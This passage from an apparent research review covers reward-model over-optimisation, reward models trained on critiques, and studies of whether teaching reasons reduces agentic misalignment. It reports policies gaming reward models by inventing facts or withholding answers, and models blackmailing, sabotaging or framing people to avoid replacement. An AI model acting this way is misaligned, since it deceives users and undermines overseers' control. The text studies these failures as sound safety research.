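so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The table applies this formula to an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 for a feature that only the worst answer has.

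| Answer | True quality | Score | Share at the start | Share at λ = 0.1 | Share at λ = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Bad, with the feature | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |
| Average score | | | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Average true quality | | | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

At first the policy mostly shifts from fair answers to good ones, and quality rises. Stronger optimisation then moves it to the bad answer, which was so rare at the start that few people would have compared it with other answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail in this way, because the policy concentrates on answers whose scores are far too high.

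Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for so many measurements, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the judge. It labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies trained on the smaller models' scores. For reinforcement learning, the judge's rating followed the curve

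rating(d) = d · (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the rating is back where it started. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the ratings, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

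The damage can take a different form. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that 41–66% of the gain in score did not show up in the ratings of two stronger reward models. Those ratings levelled off but barely fell, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. What the policies learned depended on the reward model. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests. Another gave higher scores to a show of diligence, and the two groups of policies trained on it left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

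One remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of this, again with a larger reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank each round, especially when they pooled the preferences from all rounds, but it never disappeared. For most versions, the gains were small after the third round. Fresh judgements therefore help even without explanations, and explaining them would have to add to that benefit.

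### Marking the errors in an answer

The simplest way to explain a judgement is to mark what is wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors in paragraph-long answers to questions. They trained three reward models on the marks. One checks each clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, one checks each sentence for factual errors, and one judges whether the whole answer leaves anything out. The reward at token t is

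rₜ = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β log [π(aₜ) / π₀(aₜ)]

where wₖ is the weight of reward model k, aₜ is the token, and the last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Suppose a model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. It first answers, falsely, "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes", then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there. With the weights Wu and colleagues used, the first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the error, and the second gets +0.3 and +0.5. A preference-based reward model would give the whole answer a single score, say −0.35, so training would also discourage the true sentence.

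Annotators rated the resulting policy's answers better overall than those of a policy trained on preferences for 30.5% of questions, worse for 24.5% and equal for the rest. Marking answers and giving preferences each took about six minutes per question, since giving preferences meant comparing four long answers. However, the preference-based reward model picked the better answer only 57% of the time, so it was a weak baseline.

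A second experiment, on reducing toxic language, isolates the effect of where in the text the reward arrives. An automatic toxicity scorer, rather than human marks, supplied the reward. One policy received it once, at the end of the text. The other received it after each sentence, as the change in toxicity since the previous sentence. These changes add up to the toxicity of the whole text, so a given text earned the same total reward either way, apart from a constant. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end and to 0.081 with a reward per sentence, so knowing which sentence caused the problem was useful in itself.

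Separate rewards don't prevent over-optimisation, though. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward model for relevance, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages, and its average output length rose from 102 to 179. When they removed the reward model for factual errors, the policy gave direct answers that often contained made-up information.

### Marking images, and choosing what to ask about

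Liang, He and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to generated images in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*. For 18,000 images, annotators marked points where something looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. They also clicked on the words of the prompt that the image got wrong, such as "yellow" if the prompt asked for a yellow cat and the cat was black. Finally, they gave each image four scores. A model then learned to predict all of these annotations for new images. It was better at locating implausible regions than at identifying the wrong words, of which it found only about a third.

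To improve Muse, an image generator, Liang and colleagues produced eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, kept the best one if its predicted plausibility was high enough, and fine-tuned Muse on these. On 100 new prompts, people found the fine-tuned version's images more plausible than the original's 52% of the time and less plausible 17% of the time. This gain came from filtering by a predicted score, so it doesn't show that the marks helped. They also repainted regions of images predicted to be faulty, but showed only examples of the results.

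A successor, *RPO* (2025), replaces the marks with written criticism, which a model turns into instructions for editing the image. Here too the explanation did not always help, as GPT-4o wrote better editing instructions directly from the image and prompt than after first writing its own criticism.

Detailed feedback can even produce a worse reward model. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on people's overall satisfaction with about 5,000 images. Their other models first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or funny, and then combined them into an overall score. The first model predicted satisfaction better, even ignoring the extra work of collecting feedback on each attribute.

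The attribute scores came from other models, so they may not have matched people's judgements. To remove that problem, Collins and colleagues defined a "good" image by a fixed rule based on three of the attributes. Training on those three now beat training on the overall verdict. Adding the other attributes helped little, and using only the others made the reward model much worse. So a detailed judgement has to cover the qualities that decide the verdict, and a designer who fixes the list of questions in advance may leave them out. Free-text criticism lets the expert choose what to mention.

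### A loop with written feedback

Ye and Benton (2026) test how far such criticism stretches an expert's time in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. Direct training of the policy on criticism has to deal with one output at a time. Here the criticism trains the reward model, which can then score any number of outputs. The loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy on the reward model's scores.
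2. Stop when the expert's ratings start to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Have the expert criticise and score a sample of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Update the reward model with this feedback and go back to the first step.

In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. The reward model started as a copy of the model in training, with a prompt to criticise an output and score it from 0 to 100. Stronger models acted as the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans.

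Ye and Benton report the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (S − S₀) / (S_max − S₀)

where S is the expert's average score after training and S₀ the score before it. S_max is the score after training directly on the expert's own scores, which took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. That raised the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18. Recovering 80% of the gap therefore means about 31 points for stories.

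| Reward model | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on full feedback, smaller samples | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on full feedback, larger samples | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

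A rubric, a list of criteria with scoring instructions, was usually the best way to put feedback into the prompt. The expert model wrote each rubric from only ten graded outputs. For stories, the researchers generated 20 rubrics, tested them against the expert's scores on 800 other outputs and averaged the best three. Most of the expert's work therefore went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. Nearly all the improvement came from the first round. On research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original reward model, which recovered 39% of the gap without a rubric. Optimising the policy's own prompt instead of its weights recovered nothing on stories and 25% on plans.

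Fine-tuning worked much better. The reward model learned to reproduce the expert's criticism, then the reasoning about the score, then the score. It received new examples every few hundred steps, and these updates mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted the story-writing policy from scratch, reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap. The first-round model, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not.

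### Is it the explanation that helps?

Two further versions on the story task address this question. One used a reward model that learned to predict the expert's scores without the criticism. It started with 20,000 graded stories and received 10,000 more in each round, the same amounts as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but every time the policy over-optimised against the reward model within 200 steps.

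The other version used the expert's criticism without the scores. The reward model graded a story with the criticism in its prompt, then learned to produce the same grading without the criticism. This is self-distillation of the judge instead of the policy. With 3,000 criticisms at the start and 1,500 more per round, this version recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on full gradings with the same amount of data.

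The version with scores alone had almost seven times as many examples and still failed. If the criticism made the difference, writing it would be a better use of an expert's time than scoring, even if it took six times as long. But the reward model trained on scores output a number directly, whereas the others reasoned in writing first, so some of the robustness may come from that reasoning and not from anything the expert explained. A fairer control would be a reward model that writes its own reasoning before scoring and is trained only on whether its score matches the expert's.

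Criticism without scores may also have worked because a detailed critique usually shows how good the critic thinks a story is, so the reward model could infer much of the score. Leaving out the scores is still convenient for human experts, since many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to choose between scores of 61 and 64.

Ye and Benton also looked for a way to predict whether a reward model would be useful before training a policy on it. If training raises the probability of each output in proportion to its advantage under the reward model, then the expected change in the expert's score is roughly

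ΔJ ≈ η · E[A_expert · A_reward model]

where η is the step size and A the advantage. A positive correlation between the two advantages should therefore mean that training helps. Among similar reward models, a higher correlation did tend to give better results. But the formula mostly predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling, possibly because a policy can suddenly become incoherent or far too wordy. Measuring the correlation reliably also took around 1,000 expert judgements.

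The method still requires a lot of a human expert's time. Fine-tuning on only a few gradings made the reward model agree less with the expert than it had before, so the method needs thousands of gradings up front. The most efficient fine-tuning run on stories used about 7,500. At 20 minutes each, those would take about 2,500 hours, which is too much for one busy specialist, though a team could do it.

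No human expert took part, and a language model's feedback is probably easier to learn from. Its criticism is long and follows a set procedure, and the reward model can imitate its style. Human criticism varies more, which may be why Scheurer and colleagues' early result on summaries did not hold up with paid annotators. Opus also judged the final outputs, so the scores measure how well the policy met Opus's standards, not whether people would enjoy the stories. Even direct training on Opus's scores eventually made the outputs repetitive, and the researchers had to stop it early. They used only two tasks and one or two runs per method, and tested the scores-only and criticism-only versions only on stories.

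### Learning from critiques that people wrote

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses human criticism. Its reward model compares two answers, writes a short critique and picks the better one. Developers usually train such models by rewarding the correct choice, but with only two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a specialised model with seven billion parameters. In mathematics, where a guess is rarely right, correct answers almost never came with flawed reasoning.

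The method therefore adds a bonus for agreeing with a person's reasons:

- a critique in the wrong format earns −1,
- a wrong choice earns 0,
- a correct choice earns 1, plus λ if the critique is similar enough to the human one.

To measure similarity, GPT-5 mini lists the main arguments in the human's and the model's critiques and computes an F1 score. The model earns the bonus if the score exceeds 0.5. Suppose the person makes two arguments and the model makes three. If one matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the model gets no bonus. If two match, F1 is 0.8 and it does. GPT-5 mini is much more accurate when it has a human critique for comparison. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 86% of the time with human critiques and 49% of the time without them.

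Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples had human critiques. For the rest, a second model learned to predict the bonus and was continually updated as the reward model's critiques changed. In a smaller trial with human critiques for half the data, this method did about as well as having human critiques for all the data. Giving the bonus only where a human critique existed did worse than using no critiques.

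Across seven tests of choosing the better answer, the seven-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (Wang and colleagues report the first figure as 64.8%, which isn't the average of their seven scores.) The improvement is small but occurs on every test. Ordinary reward models with eight billion parameters, which output only a number, scored 66–69% on the same tests, but they were built from different base models and training data.

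Accuracy on fixed pairs of answers is a poor guide to how a reward model holds up when a policy trains on it. In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained one policy with each version of their reward model for 100 steps. Four language model judges preferred the policy trained with human critiques 52% of the time and the other 39% of the time. The policy trained with human critiques also gave shorter answers. As in the story-writing experiments, explanations made more difference to the policy than the reward model's accuracy would suggest. But 100 steps is a short run, and no people judged the answers.

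Rewarding explanations also gives the model something new to exploit. When Wang and colleagues measured similarity by recall alone, the reward model listed as many criticisms as it could, which made some likely to match the person's. When they used F1, long training led the model to keep repeating the same criticism, and its choices became less accurate. The researchers then told GPT-5 mini to score any repetitive critique as zero.

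## Does teaching a model the reasons for good conduct carry over to new situations?

A critique of one story can help a reward model judge other stories. Similarly, some developers now teach language models general reasons for good conduct, hoping that the models will apply them in situations that nobody thought to include in training.

Much of this work concerns agentic misalignment, in which a model that acts on its own does something harmful to protect its goals or avoid replacement. In the best-known test, a model learns from fictional company emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed the training of its Claude models in response to such tests. A shorter account from Anthropic, also titled *Teaching Claude why*,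 reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.

### Good conduct with and without deliberation

Kutasov and colleagues ran three tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the tests. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average fell only to 15%, although every training example showed good conduct in a very similar situation.

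The researchers then generated responses with an extra instruction in the prompt and removed the instruction before training, a form of self-distillation. The most effective instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. The new responses discussed ethics and values more, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%.

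Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but the two sets of responses they compared probably differed in both, with shorter reasons in one set and fuller reasons in the other. In one example without the extra instruction, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In an example with the instruction, the model considers its ethical obligations at more length, and also decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels.

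In the most efficient training data, the "difficult advice" conversations, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The model advises the user but isn't tempted itself. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model declines to choose a threshold, explains the risks on both sides and suggests ways to speed up approval. Claude wrote these conversations, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave.

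| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with deliberation, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues say the advice data achieved the same improvement 28 times more efficiently. That factor fits the 85-million-token set, but the set that reached 3% was only about ten times as large as the advice data. The last figure in the table is inferred from their report that skipping the final rewrite raised misconduct to 19%, a 19-fold difference, though elsewhere they give the rate after advice training as zero.

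Without the rewrite, training on ethical advice hardly helped, even though the first versions of the answers came from a prompt that encouraged the model to follow the constitution. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both, but this comparison can't show which.

### Training close to the test

Training on test-like scenarios reduced misconduct on the three tests, but not on a broader automated assessment that covered other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on that assessment, although its training data looked much less like the three tests.

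One likely reason is that the test-like scenarios all have the same structure. The model has a strong goal, something threatens that goal, and an unethical solution is available. A model can learn to decline whenever it recognises this pattern. Its test score then measures how well it recognises the pattern and no longer indicates how it will behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such scenarios risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

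Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling its agentic misalignment tests. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on these tests. For Haiku 4.5, at least, that score is weak evidence of good conduct in new situations, because its training included similar scenarios.

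The advice data isn't fully independent of the tests either. The researchers generated it starting from a summary of the unwanted behaviour, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also compared many datasets on the same tests before choosing this one, which favours data that happens to suit those tests. The result on the broader assessment is therefore better evidence of generalisation than the 1% misconduct rate on those tests.

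The published scenarios have since become too familiar to be useful. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four models from three developers all avoided the harmful action in the blackmail scenario and in one about corporate espionage, though each condition had only a few runs. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a separate set of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved well and reasoned fully about the situation in 99.5% of cases, but this can't show which part of its training was responsible. Anthropic's follow-up case studies describe agents in other simulated settings that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

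### Identical examples, different values

A model may also learn reasons before it sees any examples of good conduct. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) start with a model that has only learned to predict text. They train it on synthetic documents that discuss a specification of the intended behaviour and the reasons for it, and then fine-tune it on example conversations.

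Their first experiment used conversations about cheese. The assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for instance, which could come from a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. The bird photographs had the same ambiguity, since both beaks and branches fit the labels. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B was first trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to support for America.

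Both copies were then trained on the same conversations about cheese. The first came to prefer more affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second expressed more pro-American opinions on economics and culture. Models that received the documents but not the conversations showed the intended values less strongly. In Hase and Bansal's terms, the documents changed the prior, which changed the rule the model inferred from the examples.

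Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the released materials allowed, on six models. They point out that documents about America could make a model more pro-American even without the cheese examples. To isolate the effect of the combination, they calculated

T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

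where T measures how strongly the model shows a value. Suppose a model chooses the more affordable item 50% of the time with neither, 55% with examples only, 60% with documents only and 75% with both. The result is 75 − 55 − 60 + 50, or 10 points.

They did this for both values in each of the six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's results were 16 points for America and −4 for affordability. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect is small and inconsistent in models of this size. They used only one training run per condition, whereas Li and colleagues used four.

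The results on agentic misalignment held up better. Here the specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were short conversations in which the assistant reasoned in writing before answering. In the tests, the model managed a company's email and discovered that it might be replaced. It then had a chance to prevent this by harming people or the company. The table shows the misconduct rates that Li and colleagues reported and those that Baines and colleagues measured on the same released models.

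| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, remeasured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, remeasured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Examples only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Baines and colleagues also trained their own versions. Qwen2.5's misconduct rate was 6% after training on documents and examples, and 44% after training on examples only. This is good evidence that the method works on these tests. However, the specification and the tests were both about self-preservation, so the model had to apply familiar principles in an unfamiliar format, a long task with tools instead of a short conversation.

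Li and colleagues report that the documents cut the number of example conversations needed to reach a given misconduct rate by a factor of 10 to 60, not counting the 41 million tokens in the documents themselves. With up to 80,000 conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct without the documents, so the documents help most when examples are scarce.

### How easily later training overrides the documents

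Real training data contains mistakes, so Baines and colleagues replaced some of the good examples with examples of the opposite conduct. When they replaced 2%, the misconduct rate of Qwen2.5 trained on the documents rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. When they replaced 20%, the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate of 67%. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when they replaced 80%.

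They found the same weakness in an invented task where a model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of rules loosely based on fairness or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples for which both approaches gave the same answer. On new cases where the approaches differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the training examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. But in conversation the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking a model about its principles can be a poor test of whether it follows them.

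The documents also helped only partly with rules the examples didn't cover. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven deciding rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models gained less when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone apply them.

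This experiment is better evidence about teaching descriptions of rules than about teaching the reasons for them. The charter awards a run to the crew with fewer runs that year, then breaks ties by days since each crew's last run, and then by further criteria. A model could not work out the exact order of these steps from the general idea of fairness, so it can't derive a missing rule from the reason for the others.

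### Do the reasons cause the improvement?

Li and colleagues tested this most directly by writing three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed subrules that were as long as the explanations. All three used the same amount of training data, so neither specification length nor the number of training tokens can explain a difference between the second and third.

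Adding subrules and adding explanations both reduced misconduct, so part of the benefit came from spelling out the rules in more detail. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such advantage. They trained gpt-oss-20b on three versions of a constitution with five rules. One version gave no reason for the rules, one told the model to follow them because the constitution assigns them, and one derived four of the rules from the fifth, support for America. In that version, for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

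The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. By the end of training, all three models were about equally harmful. In 92% of cases where they gave a harmful answer, the models had first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The value-based model did this about as often as the others. Before this training, it had behaved about as well as the original gpt-oss-20b on a test of agentic misalignment, and the other two had behaved somewhat worse.

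The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded misconduct, which is a much harsher test than an unfamiliar situation. They also trained each version only once, on one fairly small model. Concern for America's standing is a weak reason to avoid harm, since it gives a model no reason to withhold a harmful answer that wouldn't damage that standing. Still, the result suggests that not every value attached to a rule makes a model follow it more reliably.

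Another possibility is that documents about good conduct help mainly by drawing attention to the subject. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI stayed better aligned after further training. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers used 340 million tokens of that study's documents to train a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on documents about AI systems that chose the right action and why they rejected the alternative, another was trained on documents about systems that chose the wrong one, and a third skipped this stage.

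On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy did best and the second worst. On tests in ordinary conversation, both did at least as well as the copy trained without documents, and usually about as well as each other. On agentic tests, all three copies had similar averages. The documents about misbehaving AI serve as a control, like random highlights in image experiments, and the results suggest that the specific lesson often didn't matter. OpenAI also raises the possibility that such documents make models better at noticing when they are being tested.

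One exception was the blackmail test, where the copy trained on good conduct did better than the one trained on misconduct. None of the copies received safety training afterwards, so the study doesn't test the combination of documents and good examples that both Kutasov and colleagues and Li and colleagues found most effective.

Good conduct can also generalise without anyone teaching the reasons for it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 tests unlike the training data, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. When all the added conversations were about health,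 it improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects, including reward hacking in code.

The rewards caused this, because rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations gave no significant gain on any of ten tests. The model refused more often on the alignment tests (24% of cases compared with 13%), but it also did better on questions that both models answered. On 16 tests drawn from real use, the average gain was only 3.6 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues didn't compare their rewards with training on reasons, so teaching reasons might still work better or need less data. But improvement in unfamiliar situations doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the reasons for good conduct.

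In Anthropic's comparison, the drop from 15% to 3% probably wasn't caused by a difference in which model wrote the responses, because the same model appears to have written them with and without the extra instruction. Length is harder to rule out. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 responses per set, but responses with more deliberation could still be longer. Shah and colleagues found that even randomly ordered words from other explanations improved ratings of conversations, so some of the benefit here may also come from practice with ethical vocabulary.

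Variety also helps on its own. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training, misconduct on the three tests fell faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same. The advice conversations covered different problems from the test-like scenarios and put the model in a different role, so their success can't be credited entirely to the reasons.

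The reasons taught in these studies also differ from the explanations annotators write for individual examples. The developers choose general principles, and language models write the documents and most of the answers that apply them. The cheese experiment comes closest to explaining labels, but it uses the same reason for every preference. People who explain thousands of separate judgements may give different reasons for the same verdict, as the e-SNLI annotators did for the sweatshirt and the tank top.
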